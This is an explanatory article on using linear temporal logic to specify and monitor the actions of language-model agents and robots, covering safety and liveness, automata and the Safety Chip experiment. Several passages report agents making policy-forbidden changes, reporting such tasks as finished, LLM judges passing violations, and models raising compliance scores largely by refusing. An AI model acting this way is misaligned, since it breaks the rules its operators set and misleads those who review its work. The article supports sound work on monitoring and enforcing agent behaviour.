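# Linear temporal logic as a layer between human requirements and the actions of learned agents

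## Traces, formulas and the two kinds of requirement

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about the order and recurrence of events in a sequence. It adds operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic, so that a sentence such as "never open a customer's record before the customer has logged in" can be written as a formula that a program can evaluate. Engineers have long used LTL to specify and verify computer programs and chips. Researchers now also apply it to learned agents, which are systems that use a trained model to choose their actions, such as a language model that calls software tools, a robot, or a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). The formulas and the software that evaluates them form a layer between the requirements people state in ordinary language and the agent's actions.

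Linear temporal logic grew out of a logic of tenses that the philosopher Arthur Prior built in the 1950s, partly out of an interest in free will and foreknowledge (Vardi 2008, *From Church and Prior to PSL*). Pnueli brought the idea to program verification in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on correctness had mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli wanted to cover operating systems and similar programs, for which halting is abnormal and correctness means responding to every request. He relied mainly on two operators, G ("henceforth always") and F ("it will be that"). Together they give G(p → F q), which is true when, every time p holds, q holds at the same step or later.

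Pnueli had already noted a requirement that this pattern does not cover: a system should not serve a later request for a resource before an earlier one. Three years later, Gabbay, Pnueli and colleagues (1980) analysed this kind of fairness in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* and added the operator "until".

Pnueli's framework covers anything that moves from state to state in discrete steps, and the 1977 paper lists robot-driving programs among its examples. The logic therefore applies to learned agents too, since a formula refers only to the sequence of steps and not to how the agent chose them.

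### A run as a trace

A customer-service agent can be a language model with tools for opening customer records, paying refunds and handling tickets. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent of this kind, the retail agent in the τ-bench benchmark. Its written policy requires it to confirm the customer's identity before any task, and to pay refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test case, a customer asks to return a digital camera and supplies the order number. An agent guarded by DynaGuard, a second language model that checks outputs against a written policy, looked up the order at once and disclosed its details. Looking up an order is a normal part of the job, but it was wrong here because the agent had not first confirmed the customer's identity.

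A simplified version of this agent needs seven atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts about one step:

- auth: the customer logs in successfully at this step
- read: the agent opens a customer record
- refund: the agent pays a refund
- approved: an unused approval for the refund is in force
- open: the agent opens a support ticket
- closed: the agent closes the ticket
- done: the agent ends the run

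A trace is the sequence of steps in one run, where each step is recorded as the set of propositions true at that step. Here is a trace of six steps, numbered from zero by convention.

| Position | What happens | Propositions true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent opens a ticket for a customer who wants a refund | open |
| 1 | The customer logs in | auth |
| 2 | The agent opens the customer's record | read |
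| 3 | A supervisor approves the refund | approved |
| 4 | The agent pays the refund, which uses up the approval | approved, refund |
| 5 | The agent closes the ticket and ends the run | closed, done |

A labelling function has to produce the right-hand column, and for a tool-calling agent that function is usually code that inspects the log. Kamath and colleagues keep a trace containing the inputs and outputs of every tool call and the state of the tools. Their rule for looking up an order accepts an earlier identity check only if it returned a real user who owns the order. A developer who instead sets auth to true whenever the agent calls the login tool will get a different trace from the same run. LTL formulas refer only to the propositions, so a wrong label can give a wrong verdict even when the formula is right.

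### Formulas and their truth at a position

Every atomic proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ (not φ), φ ∧ ψ (both), X φ (φ at the next step) and φ U ψ (φ until ψ). That is the whole syntax; the rest is abbreviation. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings, so φ → ψ is false only where φ is true and ψ is false. The other temporal operators reduce to "until":

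- F φ is short for true U φ.
- G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ: at no later point does φ fail.
- φ W ψ, "weak until", is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

A formula is true or false at a position of a trace, and that position serves as "now". The definitions below follow Vardi and add the weak until operator.

| Formula | True at position i when | In the six-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at i + 1 | X auth is true at 0 and false at 1 |
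| F φ | φ is true at some j ≥ i | F refund is true at 0 to 4 and false at 5 |
| G φ | φ is true at every j ≥ i | G ¬read is false at 0 and true at 3 |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at some j ≥ i, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j | ¬read U auth is true at 0 and false at 3 |
| φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true at i, or G φ is true at i | ¬read W auth is true at 0 and also at 3 |

The two kinds of "until" give different results at position 3. There, ¬read U auth fails because no login follows, but ¬read W auth holds because the agent opens no further record.

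A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at position 0. The six-step trace satisfies G(refund → approved) because both propositions hold at position 4 and the implication is trivially true at the other five positions, where there is no refund. It also satisfies G(open → F closed), because the only ticket opens at position 0 and closes at position 5. It does not satisfy G(read → auth), because the agent opens a record at position 2, where auth is false. The agent did nothing wrong, but auth marks the moment of login, whereas approved marks a condition that lasts. A rule about something that happened earlier therefore needs an "until", a proposition that stays true after the event, or one of the past-time operators that some versions of LTL include.

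The future includes the present in these definitions. If an agent sends its login call and its record call together and the labelling function treats the pair as one step, auth and read are both true at that step. The formula ¬read U auth is then satisfied, even if the record call ran first.

Classical LTL is defined over infinite traces, but most agent runs end. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) represents a terminating run as an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever, and the verdicts above do the same. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* sets out the alternative, a version of the logic for finite traces called LTLf. LTL formulas are evaluated on one run at a time, whereas branching-time logics can also describe other runs that might have happened.

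### Safety and liveness

Requirements differ in how an agent can break them. If an agent must not pay refunds without approval, it breaks the requirement at the step where it pays one, and nothing it does later can undo the breach. If it must eventually close a ticket, no single step breaks the requirement, because the agent might still close the ticket at the next step. Leslie Lamport described these two classes in 1977 and called them safety and liveness. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Lamport later defined safety formally, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness.

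The notion that makes the distinction exact is the bad prefix. For Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, a finite sequence of steps is a bad prefix for a requirement when every endless continuation of it violates the requirement. It is minimal when no shorter beginning of it is already bad. Any extension of a bad prefix is bad too. Write P for the set of endless traces that meet a requirement. Then:

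- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if no finite sequence is a bad prefix, so that for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β with αβ in P.

Three requirements on the customer-service agent show how this sorts things.

The requirement that the agent pay no refund without an approval in force is a safety property, written G(refund → approved). Without the approval, the example run begins {open}, {auth}, {read}, { }, {refund}. These five steps are a minimal bad prefix, since the first four contain no refund and could still continue in a way that satisfies the formula.

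The requirement that every ticket the agent opens gets closed can be written G(open → F closed). This is a liveness property, of the type Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to". Whatever the agent has done so far, one more step with closed true meets the requirement for every ticket already opened, however long it has waited, because the propositions carry no ticket numbers. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property. If each ticket must be closed within two steps of opening, the agent has irreparably broken the requirement once the second step passes without a closing.

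The requirement *the customer logs in, and the agent opens no record before that* is written ¬read U auth, and it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. An agent can violate it by opening a record first, which leaves a bad prefix, so it is not a liveness property. A run can also violate it by continuing forever with no login and no record opened, which leaves no bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. A finite log can prove the first kind of violation but not the second. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi, in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, call a requirement with at least one bad prefix, such as this one, "counterable".

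The third requirement splits into (¬read W auth) ∧ F auth. The left half is a safety property and the right half is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider make the same split for "until" in general, then prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces that contain no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property that includes all of P. Let L be the set of traces that are either in P or outside S. A trace is in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. Otherwise, the beginning is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

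The distinction between safety and liveness matters because the two require different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically needs a measure of remaining work that cannot keep decreasing forever. A requirement that combines the two needs both arguments.

Many safety formulas can be recognised by their syntax. If the only temporal operators left after pushing all negations inward to the atomic propositions are G and X, the formula is a safety formula. Kupferman and Vardi credit this result to A. Prasad Sistla. The refund rule passes this test, and so does the two-step deadline when written as G(open → (closed ∨ X closed ∨ X X closed)). The test is sufficient but not necessary, because ¬read W auth fails it and is still a safety formula. Deciding whether an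 arbitrary formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

### From a formula to an automaton

Software usually compiles a formula into an automaton instead of searching the trace again at every step. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time and changes state according to which propositions are true. For ¬read W auth, three states are enough. The automaton starts in "waiting". A step with auth true moves it to "free", where it stays. A step with read true and auth false moves it to "broken", where it also stays, and the steps so far then form a bad prefix. For G(open → F closed) there are two states, "clear" and "owing". A step that opens a ticket without closing one leads to "owing", and a step that closes one leads back to "clear". Neither state marks a failure. The automaton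 accepts an endless trace if it is in "clear" infinitely often, a rule named after the logician Julius Richard Büchi. Vardi, with Pierre Wolper and Sistla, showed in 1983 that every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton. Its size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and an automaton that detects every bad prefix of a safety formula can be larger still, doubly exponential in the worst case. The usual defence of this approach is that the formulas people write are short.

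## Why put a formal layer between requirements and actions

The refund rule in the customer-service example fits in one English sentence, and a developer can paste that sentence into the agent's prompt. A formula costs more. Someone has to choose propositions, write a labelling function, check the formula and run a monitor. The argument for paying that cost rests on five claims:

- A formula has one meaning.
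- A machine can evaluate it.
- People find it easier to check a formula than to write one.
- A formula does not depend on how the agent works inside.
- One formula can serve as a monitor, a shield that blocks actions, a check on plans and a training objective.

### Testing the five claims

Even careful readers can disagree about how to apply a policy written in English. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged whether airline and retail agents had complied with a written policy in 120 conversations. They agreed on 65% of the conversations. After meeting to settle the criteria, they agreed on 74%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31.

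A formula removes this kind of disagreement because the definitions of its operators determine whether a given trace satisfies it. Those definitions don't determine which formula the English sentence meant, however. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with the strong "until", and "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" with the weak one. The first formula therefore requires the fish to be put in the fridge eventually, while the second doesn't require a visit to the bookshelf, and nothing in the English explains this difference.

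Once a trace is labelled with propositions, a program can evaluate a formula on it without any judgement and will reach the same verdict every time. The main advantage over using a language model as a judge is that the verdict follows from the stated rule. Consistency is only a small advantage, since Im's language model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. However, some formulas can't be decided until late in a run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks rules on tool calls before the calls run, but checks any rule that something must eventually happen only after the run is over.

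*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is the usual evidence for the claim about checking. It tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. Students got 47% of their answers wrong when writing formulas for English sentences, and 23 to 24% wrong when putting formulas into English. For researchers, the error rates were 28% and 15%. Reading was therefore less error-prone than writing, though about half of one student group misread "until" as its weak form.

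A reviewer has to notice when a formula is wrong, which is a different task from paraphrasing it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something closer to this by asking 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether a set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a grid-world game of capture the flag. The constraints were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL suited to continuous systems. Average accuracy was 45%. Participants also tended to approve the constraints, which made them more accurate on valid sets and less accurate on invalid ones. Predicting the effect of a whole set of constraints is harder than comparing one formula with one sentence, so the 45% figure probably understates how well people check single rules. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because in a safety review it lets bad rules through.

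Independence from the agent's internals is easier to defend, since a formula refers only to the trace. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) bases its approach on the same point, that engineers can control the interface between an agent and the systems it acts on. Elkoussy and Perez applied the same constraints to seven language models, but the effect of enforcement depended on the model. When the software blocked a rule-breaking call and warned the model, average compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for two that had started near the top.

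Elkoussy and Perez also tested whether one specification can serve several purposes. They used theirs to score finished runs, block tool calls and train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On two kinds of procedure held out of the training data, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%, and the compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The rules may not account for the whole gain, because compliance made up only half of the training reward. The other half depended on the final answer and on similarity to a reference run. The compliance score is the share of constraints met, weighted by values the researchers chose, so the model gets partial credit where a single formula would only pass or fail it. One specification can therefore serve several purposes, but each use needs some adaptation.

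### Three senses of "task-agnostic"

People can mean three things when they call an LTL layer task-agnostic, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most modest reason for a formal layer is that it can describe all tasks in one language. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses LTL for this reason. Its benchmark combines two household simulators, one that defines goals as final states and one whose goals involve ordered actions. Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that a logical formula about the final state cannot express order, and that a reward function can express preferences over whole runs but usually not compactly. LTL handles both kinds of goal and gives the modules that interpret goals, choose subgoals and plan actions a common format. Their version has only one temporal connective, "then", and omits "always" and "until" because their tasks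 did not need them. It is therefore better evidence for LTL as a notation for goals than as a notation for standing rules. *LogicGuard* (2025) applies LTL constraints to an agent's actions in household tasks and in mining diamonds in Minecraft.

A stronger sense is that the same rule holds whatever the agent's current goal is. G(refund → approved) applies whether the customer wants a refund, a replacement or a new delivery address. A safety layer needs rules like this because nobody can list every goal in advance. Some automatic checks depend on the task instead. Im compared the language-model judge with a simple coded check that detects whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change. That check needs a label for each task to indicate whether a change is expected, which a rule defining when a cancellation is allowed would not need.

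In the third sense, the agent itself is a single trained policy that accepts any formula as its instruction and tries to satisfy it, including formulas that were not in its training. Such an agent needs special training, whereas a monitor for the refund rule can be added to an agent that was never trained on formulas.

### The Safety Chip experiment

Yang and colleagues ran an early test of the layer on language-model agents. They released the work in September 2023 and presented it at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2024. They used GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0613) as the language model throughout.

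In this design, a person writes constraints in English, a language model translates each one into a formula over a fixed vocabulary, and a person who knows LTL checks the result. Software joins the formulas with "and" and compiles them into one automaton. The agent proposes one action at a time. If an action would leave the automaton with no path to an accepting state, a monitor rejects it. The language model explains the violation in words, and the agent proposes another action.

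The monitor also checks any attempt to stop. In one example, a robot delivered a book to a bookshelf as required and then tried to stop, but the monitor blocked it because a constraint required the robot to put the mail on the office table afterwards.

The main experiment used 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Each task had one to five constraints and could be completed without breaking them. Each prompt included an example with the correct sequence of actions, so that the results would reflect how well the agents handled constraints. The "four room" tests constrained only the order in which the agent visited rooms. The "mobile manipulation" tests added constraints about objects, such as whether the robot had opened or grabbed something, in environments with about 105 objects each. A run counted as a success if it reached the goal state, and as safe if the agent never broke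 a constraint.

| Agent | Four room: success | Four room: safety | Mobile manipulation: success | Mobile manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt, original wording | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, expert-checked wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
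| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Wording the rules more carefully in English barely helped the agents that had them in their prompt. Unchecked formulas made the agent much safer but less successful, because mistranslated constraints interfered with the task. With checked formulas, the agent was safe in every run and finished 98% of its tasks.

The 100% figure follows almost directly from the design. The monitor rejects any action that would break a formula, so a violation can happen only if the formula, the propositions or the predicted effect of the action is wrong. Yang and colleagues assume perfect propositions and predictions, and the simulator supplied the true locations and states of objects. The guarantee does not hold when a robot misperceives an object's state, for example by mistaking an open fridge for a closed one.

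The comparison also changes two things at once. The Safety Chip agent had both formulas and an outside checker that flagged its mistakes and let it try again, while the agent with rules in its prompt had to do all the reasoning itself. A checker written in ordinary code might have done just as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence for checking actions outside the model, but weaker evidence for using LTL to do it.

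Yang and colleagues then tried the system on a Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They ran each of two tasks twice, with up to ten constraints per task. They also added a third agent, Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program for the robot.

| Agent | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip | 98% | 100% |

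With fewer than five constraints, the agent with rules in its prompt was safe 75% of the time and Code as Policies 70%. With more than five, the rates fell to 0% and 40%. In three further tests, where the constraints contradicted the task, the Safety Chip agent aborted without a violation, while the other two tried to finish the task and broke the constraints. The trial assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures.

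Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the figures for rules in the prompt are a poor guide to current agents. However, some newer models still have difficulty keeping to a required order. In Elkoussy and Perez's tests without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence of its tool calls.

The wider evidence is also thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents, 13 of them based on temporal logic. It gives the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

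### Prompts, judges, rewards and code

A prompt is the better place for requirements without a clear yes-or-no test, such as being patient with an upset customer, and for rules where an occasional lapse does little harm. It is easy to change and can influence the agent's plan from the start, whereas a monitor reacts only when the agent proposes an action. A prompt is not enough for a rule that the agent must never break, because nothing outside the model enforces the rule. In Im's tests, agents without safeguards made forbidden changes to the database in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. These agents ran on gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, which are no longer leading models.

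A language-model judge can assess meaning, such as whether an explanation misled the customer, but it is less reliable at judging whether a particular action was allowed. In one of Im's cases, an agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this sort. A judge running on gpt-4.1-mini passed 10 or 11 of them, even when given the policy document. Without the document, a judge running on the strongest model tested passed six. With it, that judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

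Im's coded check also caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was guaranteed because the study defines a forbidden change partly by the condition that the code tests. On compliance with the policy as a whole, the code and the gpt-4.1-mini judges did no better than a rule that always answers "compliant". It is sensible to use a judge for propositions that depend on meaning, such as "the customer has agreed", and a formula to specify what may happen before and after them.

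Reward functions have a different weakness, which *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with a small example. An agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it safely to the goal with probability 1 − p, but leaves it in a bad state forever with probability p. Only a₂ can succeed, so it is the right choice for every p below 1.

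Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses r for every step in a bad state, and each later step counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. Being stuck forever then costs 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 times as much as a single visit, so the expected penalty for a₂ is 5p times the penalty for a₁. Allowing also for the lower chance of reaching the goal, the agent prefers a₂ only if

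r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and increasing the penalty makes a₁ more attractive.

The formula ¬bad U goal avoids the problem. Action a₁ satisfies it with probability 0 and a₂ with probability 1 − p, so an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula chooses a₂ whatever p is. Littman and colleagues call such a specification environment-independent.

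A reward can still work in this example if the agent's state also records whether it has already entered a bad state. The reward can then apply a large enough penalty to the first entry only. The automaton for a formula can keep that record. Littman and colleagues therefore place the formula between the desired behaviour and the reward, and still use rewards to control the agent.

A reward function alone is the better choice when the outcomes share a unit, such as money, time or energy, and the agent should trade them off. Plain LTL can also be too strict for learning, because an agent cannot determine from any fixed number of trials whether an action keeps it in a good state forever or only almost always. Littman and colleagues therefore propose a variant of LTL in which each temporal operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step.

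Ordinary code is enough for a rule about a single step. G(refund → approved) amounts to one if-statement in front of the refund tool, and a team with only a few such rules gains little from LTL. Code is also better at counting. One constraint in the Spot trial allowed the robot to visit the hallway at most three times. The LTL formula for it mentions the hallway 13 times, while a program needs only a counter.

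Formulas become worthwhile when rules depend on the order of events over many steps, because each hand-written check then needs its own record of what has happened. They also help when a monitor, a plan checker and a training process must all apply the same rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues for stating rules declaratively and running them on a reusable engine instead of writing separate code for each application. It uses a first-order temporal logic, which is more expressive than LTL.

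### Domain-bound propositions and wrong rules

One objection is that the layer is less general than it seems, because its propositions belong to a particular domain. The pattern ¬a W b works for opening customer records and for visiting bookshelves, but someone has to define a and b and write the code that detects them in each case. A robot that cannot detect whether a stove is hot cannot use a formula about hot stoves. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) sets out when a given way of grounding propositions can express a particular robot task.

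The objection is correct, so a rule can be reused only across agents that share an interface. A rule about payments can cover every agent that uses the same payment tool, whatever its task or underlying model, but it does not apply to a robot in a kitchen.

A formal rule can also state the wrong requirement. Greenman and colleagues point out that software will apply a user's formula even if the user misunderstands it. Elkoussy and Perez had a similar problem when they tested models on questions about computer code. Their rule required every name, file path or number in an answer to appear in some tool's output, so that the models could not answer from memory. A refusal contains nothing to check, so it satisfies the rule. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, compliance rose, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals.

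The same mistake could have been made in English, but it is easier to find in a formula. Anyone can run the formula on sample traces, including a refusal, and see which ones it accepts, although this helps only if someone thinks of the right samples.

### Requirements that LTL cannot state

LTL cannot express some requirements, such as those about probability or frequency. An LTL formula is either true or false of a single run, so it cannot state that "at least 99% of tickets get closed." Probabilistic logics and statistical tests can assign a probability to a formula, but LTL itself cannot express that probability.

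LTL also cannot express graded preferences. A formula can require the agent to close a ticket, or to close it within two steps, but it cannot rank earlier closings above later ones or treat one broken rule as worse than another. Elkoussy and Perez's compliance score does rank runs, but it uses weights that are not part of the logic.

Rules about unbounded quantities are hard to express in LTL because a formula contains only finitely many propositions. As Kamath and colleagues note, first-order versions of the logic add variables that range over data. These let a rule require that every ticket gets its own closing, however many tickets there are. Plain LTL cannot express this, nor can it express that the agent has never paid more refunds than it has received approvals. A monitor for the refund rule would have to track a difference that can grow without limit, but the automaton for a formula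 has finitely many states. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window. Boolean temporal logic cannot add up numbers, so such a rule needs either a finite encoding or a richer language.

Developers can often work around these limits by doing the arithmetic in the labelling function. For example, the function can supply the proposition "this refund exceeds the price of the order", and an LTL rule can forbid paying any refund for which it is true.

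Linear temporal logic also cannot express requirements that compare runs, which computer scientists call hyperproperties. For example, a company may require its agent to treat two customers alike if they differ only in nationality. No single trace can violate that requirement, because it concerns what the agent would have done for the other customer. Elkoussy and Perez mention another example, that parallel tool calls should not interfere with one another, which their first-order language cannot express either.

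Some rules about place are hard to express in a similar range of logics. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* considers where data may travel when the connections between locations can change during a run. Whether one location lies inside another can depend on a chain of connections of any length, and even first-order temporal logic cannot express such chains in general.

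## Writing rules of the form "always, if this then that"

A conditional rule has the form G(condition → consequence), where the condition is a Boolean test of the current step and the consequence is a Boolean test of the current step or the next one. The refund rule, G(refund → approved), is an example. People who build guardrails for agents often write rules of this form without using LTL. In AgentSpec, which Im describes, each rule consists of a trigger, a predicate to test and an enforcement action.

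The form is also common in robotics. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) classified 1,216 LTL specifications from example projects for Spectra, a tool for developing robot software. By their counts, 354 link two facts about the same step and 535 link a fact about one step to a fact about the next, for a total of 73%. That total includes 129 that the researchers rewrote from versions with past-time operators. All of these specifications come from one tool, so the share may be lower elsewhere. None of the 13 LTL missions in a separate set from earlier research had this form, and nine of them required a robot to visit places in a strict order.

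### Allowed steps and allowed pairs

The label of a step is the set of propositions true at that step. With n propositions there are 2ⁿ possible labels, so the customer-service agent, which has seven propositions, has 128. A same-step rule G(p → q) excludes every label in which p is true and q is false. For example, G(refund → approved) excludes 32 of the 128. A set of same-step rules therefore amounts to a list of allowed labels, and a trace satisfies the rules exactly when all its labels are on the list.

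Conversely, same-step rules can express any list of allowed labels. Each label not on the list gets a rule whose condition describes that label completely and whose consequence is "false". For example, the rule that excludes the label {read, refund} has the condition read ∧ refund ∧ ¬auth ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬open ∧ ¬closed ∧ ¬done. This is a clumsy way to write rules, but it proves that the form can express every restriction on single steps.

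A next-step rule of the form G(p → X q) excludes every pair of adjacent labels in which the first satisfies p and the second does not satisfy q. For example, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an underwater robot that must leave any coral reef within one step, written as G(coral → X ¬coral). This rule excludes every pair of adjacent labels in which coral is true both times.

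Any list of allowed pairs can also be turned into rules. For each label a, let χₐ be the formula that describes it completely, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the labels that the list allows after a. Then write

G(χₐ → X(χ_b₁ ∨ χ_b₂ ∨ …)).

If the list allows nothing after a, the consequence is "false", so a cannot occur in an endless trace. Each label needs only one rule, so the customer-service agent needs at most 128 rules, no matter which of its 16,384 label pairs the list allows.

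A set of conditional rules can therefore specify which labels are allowed and which pairs of labels may be adjacent, and nothing else. It cannot treat the first step differently from the others, so it cannot express "The run begins with a login", which is the formula auth with no G in front. Of the 1,216 Spectra specifications, 127 were statements of this kind about the initial state.

The meaning of "next" depends on how the software records steps. Watanabe and colleagues model the underwater mission as a game in which the robot and a school of fish take turns, and their traces record the state after every turn. A robot that enters a reef is therefore still in it at the next position, because only the fish have moved. On such a trace, G(coral → X ¬coral) forbids the robot to enter a reef at all. Adding a proposition that marks the robot's turn fixes the rule: G((coral ∧ robot_turn) → X ¬coral).

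### The automata

The automaton for a same-step rule needs no memory, so it has one working state and one failure state. The automaton for a next-step rule must record only whether the condition held at the previous step.

| Rule | Current state | Step | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(refund → approved) | fine | refund without approved | broken |
| | fine | anything else | fine |
| G(coral → X ¬coral) | clear | no coral | clear |
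| | clear | coral | in coral |
| | in coral | no coral | clear |
| | in coral | coral | broken |

Both automata stay in "broken" once they reach it. On the trace {} {coral} {} {coral} {coral}, the second automaton starts in "clear" and moves to "clear", "in coral", "clear", "in coral" and then "broken". Those five steps are a minimal bad prefix. All conditional rules are safety properties because their only temporal operators are G and X.

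To check k next-step rules, a monitor has to store which of the k conditions held at the previous step. This takes k bits, so the monitor needs at most 2ᵏ states, plus one "broken" state, however long the run is.

Whether a run satisfies a rule can depend on how the logic treats the end of the run. Suppose the robot enters a reef and the run stops there. Watanabe and colleagues accept this run, because they count a finite trace as respecting a safety rule as long as it has not yet broken it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses LTLf, the logic for finite traces, in which X φ is false at the last step for every φ, so the same run breaks the rule. An LTLf user who wants the lenient verdict can write G(coral → ¬X coral), which is true at the last step because X coral is false there. The stricter version suits the reef, because a robot that stops there for good does the damage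 the rule is meant to prevent. The lenient version makes more sense for a rule such as "do not retry a failed payment at the next step", because a run that ends right after the failure contains no retry.

### Requirements that fit the form

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable reservations or change passenger counts when the policy forbids it. The booking tool accepts any well-formed call, so the action succeeds without an error and the agent may report that it has finished the task. Each case needs only one same-step rule. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, gives similar examples, such as sending money only to known recipients and never modifying a basic-economy booking.

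| Kind of requirement | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | The agent never changes the passenger count | G ¬change_count |
| Precondition | The agent cancels only refundable reservations | G(cancel → refundable) |
| Forbidden combination | The agent never modifies a basic-economy booking | G ¬(modify ∧ basic_economy) |
| Immediate reaction, same step | A supermarket robot that meets a person at the water shelf helps to lift the bottles | G((at_water ∧ person) → help) |
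| Immediate reaction, next step | The robot leaves a reef one step after entering | G(coral → X ¬coral) |
| Exact match | The robot sounds its horn at the gate and nowhere else | G(at_gate ↔ horn) |

The first three kinds differ only in wording. A prohibition is a rule whose condition is "true", and G(cancel → refundable) is equivalent to G ¬(cancel ∧ ¬refundable), so a team can use whichever version its reviewers find easiest to check. The exact match combines two rules, G(at_gate → horn) and G(horn → at_gate). Menghi and colleagues also list a delayed version, G(p ↔ X q), which splits into G(p → X q) and G(¬p → X ¬q).

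Libraries of ready-made patterns can omit even simple cases. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) translates instructions using a pattern library that includes the immediate reaction G(e → a). The patterns selected for one of its robots do not cover the forbidden combination G ¬(house_4 ∧ p_bottle_2), so a second translation method has to handle it.

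Reddy and colleagues mention a third failure, in which an agent acts on an unverified claim by the user. A conditional rule can require verification if it happens in the same step as the action. Usually it happens some steps earlier, and a rule of this form is not sufficient.

### Why conditional rules cannot state "not before"

The customer-service agent must not open a record before the customer has logged in. Consider two traces, each followed by empty steps forever:

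- Trace A: {} {auth} {} {} {read}
- Trace B: {} {} {read}

Trace A meets the requirement and trace B breaks it, but any set of conditional rules that allows trace A, however large, also allows trace B. Same-step rules in the set cannot reject trace B, because both of its labels, {} and {read}, occur in trace A. Next-step rules cannot reject it either, because all of its adjacent pairs occur in trace A: {} {} at positions 2 and 3, {} {read} at positions 3 and 4, and {read} {} at positions 4 and 5. An extra formula about the first step would not help, because both traces start with {}.

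Trace B is trace A with positions 1 and 2 removed. The removal creates no new pair of adjacent labels because positions 0 and 2 have the same label, so joining position 0 to position 3 gives the same pair as positions 2 and 3 in trace A.

The proof is a case of a general result about sets of strings. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) calls a set "strictly k-local" if a list of allowed blocks of k symbols defines it, and gives an equivalent test. The set must contain u₁xv₂ whenever it contains u₁xv₁ and u₂xv₂ and x is k − 1 symbols long. Conditional rules correspond to k = 2, where x is a single step. *Resilience for Regular Path Queries* (2024) applies the same test with a single letter as x. Applying the test to two copies of trace A, with x at position 0 in the first and position 2 in the second, gives trace B.

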